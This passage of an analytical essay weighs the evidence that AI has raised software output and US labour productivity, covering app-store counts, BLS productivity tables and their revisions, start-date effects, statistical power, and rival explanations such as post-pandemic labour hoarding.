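The measured change in new apps depends on the base year. New apps in 2025 were up 30% on 2024 but about a third below 2016. Published figures for the same period also differ. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* gives growth of 24% for 2025, also from Sensor Tower data. Appfigures counted 80% more new iPhone apps in early 2026 than a year earlier, and 60% more across Apple's and Google's stores together, according to *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why* (2026). In April, growth was higher across both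 stores (104%) than on Apple's alone (89%).

These differences are small compared with the surge. After years of flat or falling numbers of new apps, growth of 80 to 100% is far too large to be ordinary variation, and two firms found it independently. The timing also fits an AI effect, because growth accelerated after the release of AI agents that can write and test code by themselves. An easier approval process could also raise the count, but people close to the market attribute the surge to AI. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* reports that experienced developers are releasing and updating apps faster and that more people are publishing their first app.

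The app figures are therefore much stronger evidence that AI has increased software output than the package figures are evidence that it has not. But the app figures do not measure how much faster programmers have become. According to TechSpot, people with little or no coding experience are driving most of the current surge, whereas professional developers drove the earlier boom. If 1,000 programmers publish one app each per year and AI allows 1,000 other people to do the same, the number of apps doubles even if no programmer works faster.

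The value of the new apps is also uncertain. TweakTown reports that downloads have not kept up with releases and that many new apps find no audience. MacStories has seen no meaningful fall in quality, but its reviewers mostly see apps that developers choose to send them.

AI can also change what other software counts measure. A programmer who can get a small function from a language model may not need to publish or download a package for it, so AI could reduce the number of packages while increasing the amount of code. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, an AI agent can split one job into dozens of recorded changes, inflating activity counts. An analyst who tries packages, updates, apps and GitHub activity could find almost any answer, and correcting for multiple comparisons would not establish which series measures the right thing.

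### US output per hour since 2022

National productivity figures cover everything businesses sell, so they avoid counting apps that nobody uses. The main US series, in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), measures output per hour in businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. Productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022. The table shows growth since then, with each quarter's growth given as an annual rate.

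| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 0.2% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | −0.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 2026 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | | |

The quarterly rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a strong quarter is not unusual. In January 2026, Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked one such quarter to heavy investment in AI. Growth was below 1.5% in two of the next three quarters. In September, Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity in Q2* (2026) said productivity gains had "lost a bit of vigor". Growth in the following quarter was 4.9%.

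The figures also change after publication. Annualizing a quarterly change multiplies it by about four, so a 0.3% error in measured output moves the annual rate by about 1.2 percentage points.

| Growth in output per hour | First published | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Year to July–September 2025 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
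| Year to July–September 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

In August 2025, investingLive (2025) reported productivity growth of 2.4%, which an observer could have considered ordinary. By March 2026, BLS had raised the figure to 4.2%, partly because an annual revision of payroll data lowered the estimate of hours worked. Anyone comparing studies of AI and productivity therefore needs to know which data vintage each one used.

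### How the start date changes the acceleration

Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019, the period usually compared with recent growth. Whether growth has been faster since depends on where the recent period begins. The rates below come from the index that BLS published in September 2026, and each covers a period ending in April–June 2026.

| Starting quarter | Average growth a year |
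|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 2.1% |
| October–December 2022 | 2.5% |
| October–December 2023 | 2.1% |
| January–March 2025 | 2.6% |
| July–September 2025 | 1.3% |

An analyst could use the fourth row to argue that growth has risen by more than a percentage point, or the last row to argue that it has fallen slightly. Adding one more quarter of data changes the figure in the last row from 1.3% to 2.4%.

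Average annual productivity growth was 2.4% over 2023–2025, the years after ChatGPT's release, but only 1.4% over 2022–2025. The difference comes from 2022, when hours worked rose by 4% as businesses rehired after the pandemic, and productivity fell. AI can't have caused that fall, so leaving 2022 out is reasonable. But if the fall was temporary, some of the growth afterwards was only a recovery. Starting in 2019 avoids this problem by including both the fall and the recovery.

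Some analysts choose the start date from the data itself. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated growth of 2.7% a year since productivity "began to accelerate at the beginning of 2023". This calculation describes the figures fairly but doesn't test whether growth changed, because any series that varies will have grown faster after its low points. If growth has not changed and an analyst can average the latest quarters back to any of the past 15 starting points, the chance that at least one average differs significantly from its true level is more than 20%, by the same arithmetic as testing a gap every month.

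Whether growth appears to have slowed or increased also depends on how it is calculated. The annual average rose 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, which suggests that growth slowed. From the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next, growth was 2.3% in 2024 and 2.5% in 2025, which suggests that it increased. The 2024 rise in the annual average includes much of the rapid growth of late 2023, which the fourth-quarter comparison leaves out.

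### How little one national series can show

Whether productivity growth since ChatGPT's release looks unusual depends on the comparison period. Growth has averaged 2.7%, but over only 15 quarters. If the quarters were independent, that average would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. Its difference from the 2007–2019 average of 1.5% would then have a p-value of about 0.02, while its difference from the 2.2% average since 1947 would have a p-value of about 0.36.

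Even 0.02 is too low, because a recession or a hiring boom affects several quarters in a row, so the quarters are not independent. Four-quarter growth rates look smoother but add no information, since each one shares three of its four quarters with the next. Fifteen quarters contain only three non-overlapping four-quarter periods. Regressing productivity on AI use would not help, because the result could easily be spurious.

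A placebo test also has too few cases, because the years from 1947 to 2022 contain only about 20 separate periods as long as the one since ChatGPT's release. If the recent period had the fastest growth, the p-value would be about 1 in 21, or 0.048. But it is not clearly the fastest, since growth was about as high in the late 1990s.

A real effect of AI could easily go undetected. In the surveys that Meng and Chen used, US workers reported saving 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours with AI. If all that time went into extra output, AI would have raised productivity growth by about half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. With a standard error of 0.5 points, a test would detect an effect of that size only about 17% of the time, even if economists knew exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

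### The evidence for an effect of AI

Since the start of 2026, national figures have given more support to the idea that AI is raising productivity. The economist Alex Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains found in individual firms were not yet showing up in aggregate statistics. Imas changed that view in March 2026 because of new data that included a large upward revision. The revision BLS published that month came from a lower estimate of hours worked, with output unchanged, so it is consistent both with AI saving labour and with businesses hiring less for other reasons.

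The figures for July–September 2026 are harder to attribute to weak hiring, because output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours did not change. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that GDP growth was also strong. But this is a single quarter, and output grew by only 2.6% over the full year.

Output per worker has grown especially fast in the information sector, which is close to AI and includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), it rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. Output per worker usually grows faster in this sector than elsewhere, but its average growth since 2010 was 7.7%.

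We would expect this if AI made these workers more productive, though the bank says only that it may have done so. The sector includes data centres, which can sell far more computing power without hiring many people. Faster growth could come from selling AI services rather than from using AI at work, much as computer makers once accounted for most of the apparent gains from computers in manufacturing. The sector also employs only 1.8% of workers. The bank deliberately started its chart in early 2024, when AI tools were spreading quickly, so the chart cannot show whether the sector had similar bursts of growth before.

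US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effects indirectly from industry data. In their baseline model, AI is associated with higher productivity and a shift towards younger, less educated workers. The Stanford payroll study found the opposite shift in exposed occupations, so both findings should be treated with caution as descriptions of the whole economy.

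### The evidence for other causes

The most detailed case against AI as the cause of the productivity gains is Philip Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Luck argues that businesses kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their workforces shrink relative to output. This would raise output per hour without any new technology, but only until the excess workers were gone.

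Luck compared industries and found that none of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million Claude conversations, predicted which industries cut back on labour after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. An industry's earlier excess of workers did predict the cutbacks, even after controlling for AI exposure. Luck also contrasted the recent period with the late 1990s, when output growth itself rose to about 5% a year.

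This is good evidence that AI did not transform whole industries by 2024, when the detailed industry data end, but we can learn little from it about the more capable AI agents that arrived later. The link with excess workers may also partly reflect measurement error. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would appear to have too many workers that year and to cut back afterwards, even if neither happened. Luck describes hours as falling, but the BLS index of hours was roughly flat, at 105.5 in early 2023 and 105.9 in mid-2026.

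Luck also cites a measure from the San Francisco Fed that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. But these two measures differ in another way:

growth in output per hour = more equipment per hour + a more skilled workforce + total factor productivity

The San Francisco measure covers only total factor productivity, the growth left after accounting for workers and equipment. Some of the 2.5% could therefore come from new equipment, including equipment for AI, rather than from a temporary increase in effort.

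Timing is a stronger argument against crediting AI with the acceleration in productivity. In the Federal Reserve staff study *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that most of the acceleration came before generative AI spread. Productivity growth was 4 to 5% from April to December 2023, when few businesses used AI, and slowed to between 0.8 and 1.6% from late 2025 to mid-2026, when many more did. If AI's effect grew with use, productivity growth should have risen over this period, although the quarterly figures are too noisy to rule out a modest effect.

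Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong quarter that followed. They also report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians attribute such an increase to inflation rather than better software, they will underestimate real output. Productivity figures could then understate AI's benefits, while app counts can overstate them.

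The dispute already affects public budgets. According to Luck, the Congressional Budget Office added an expected productivity gain from AI to its forecast in February 2026. Luck estimates that the government could borrow about $2.2 trillion more than planned over ten years if the recent acceleration proves temporary.

Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 could test the two explanations better than a few more quarters of national data. Luck could run the same regressions on them with the same six exposure measures and the same measure of excess workers. If businesses were only shedding surplus staff, productivity growth should slow in the industries that had the largest surplus. If AI is now having a large effect, growth should increase most in the industries that use it most.
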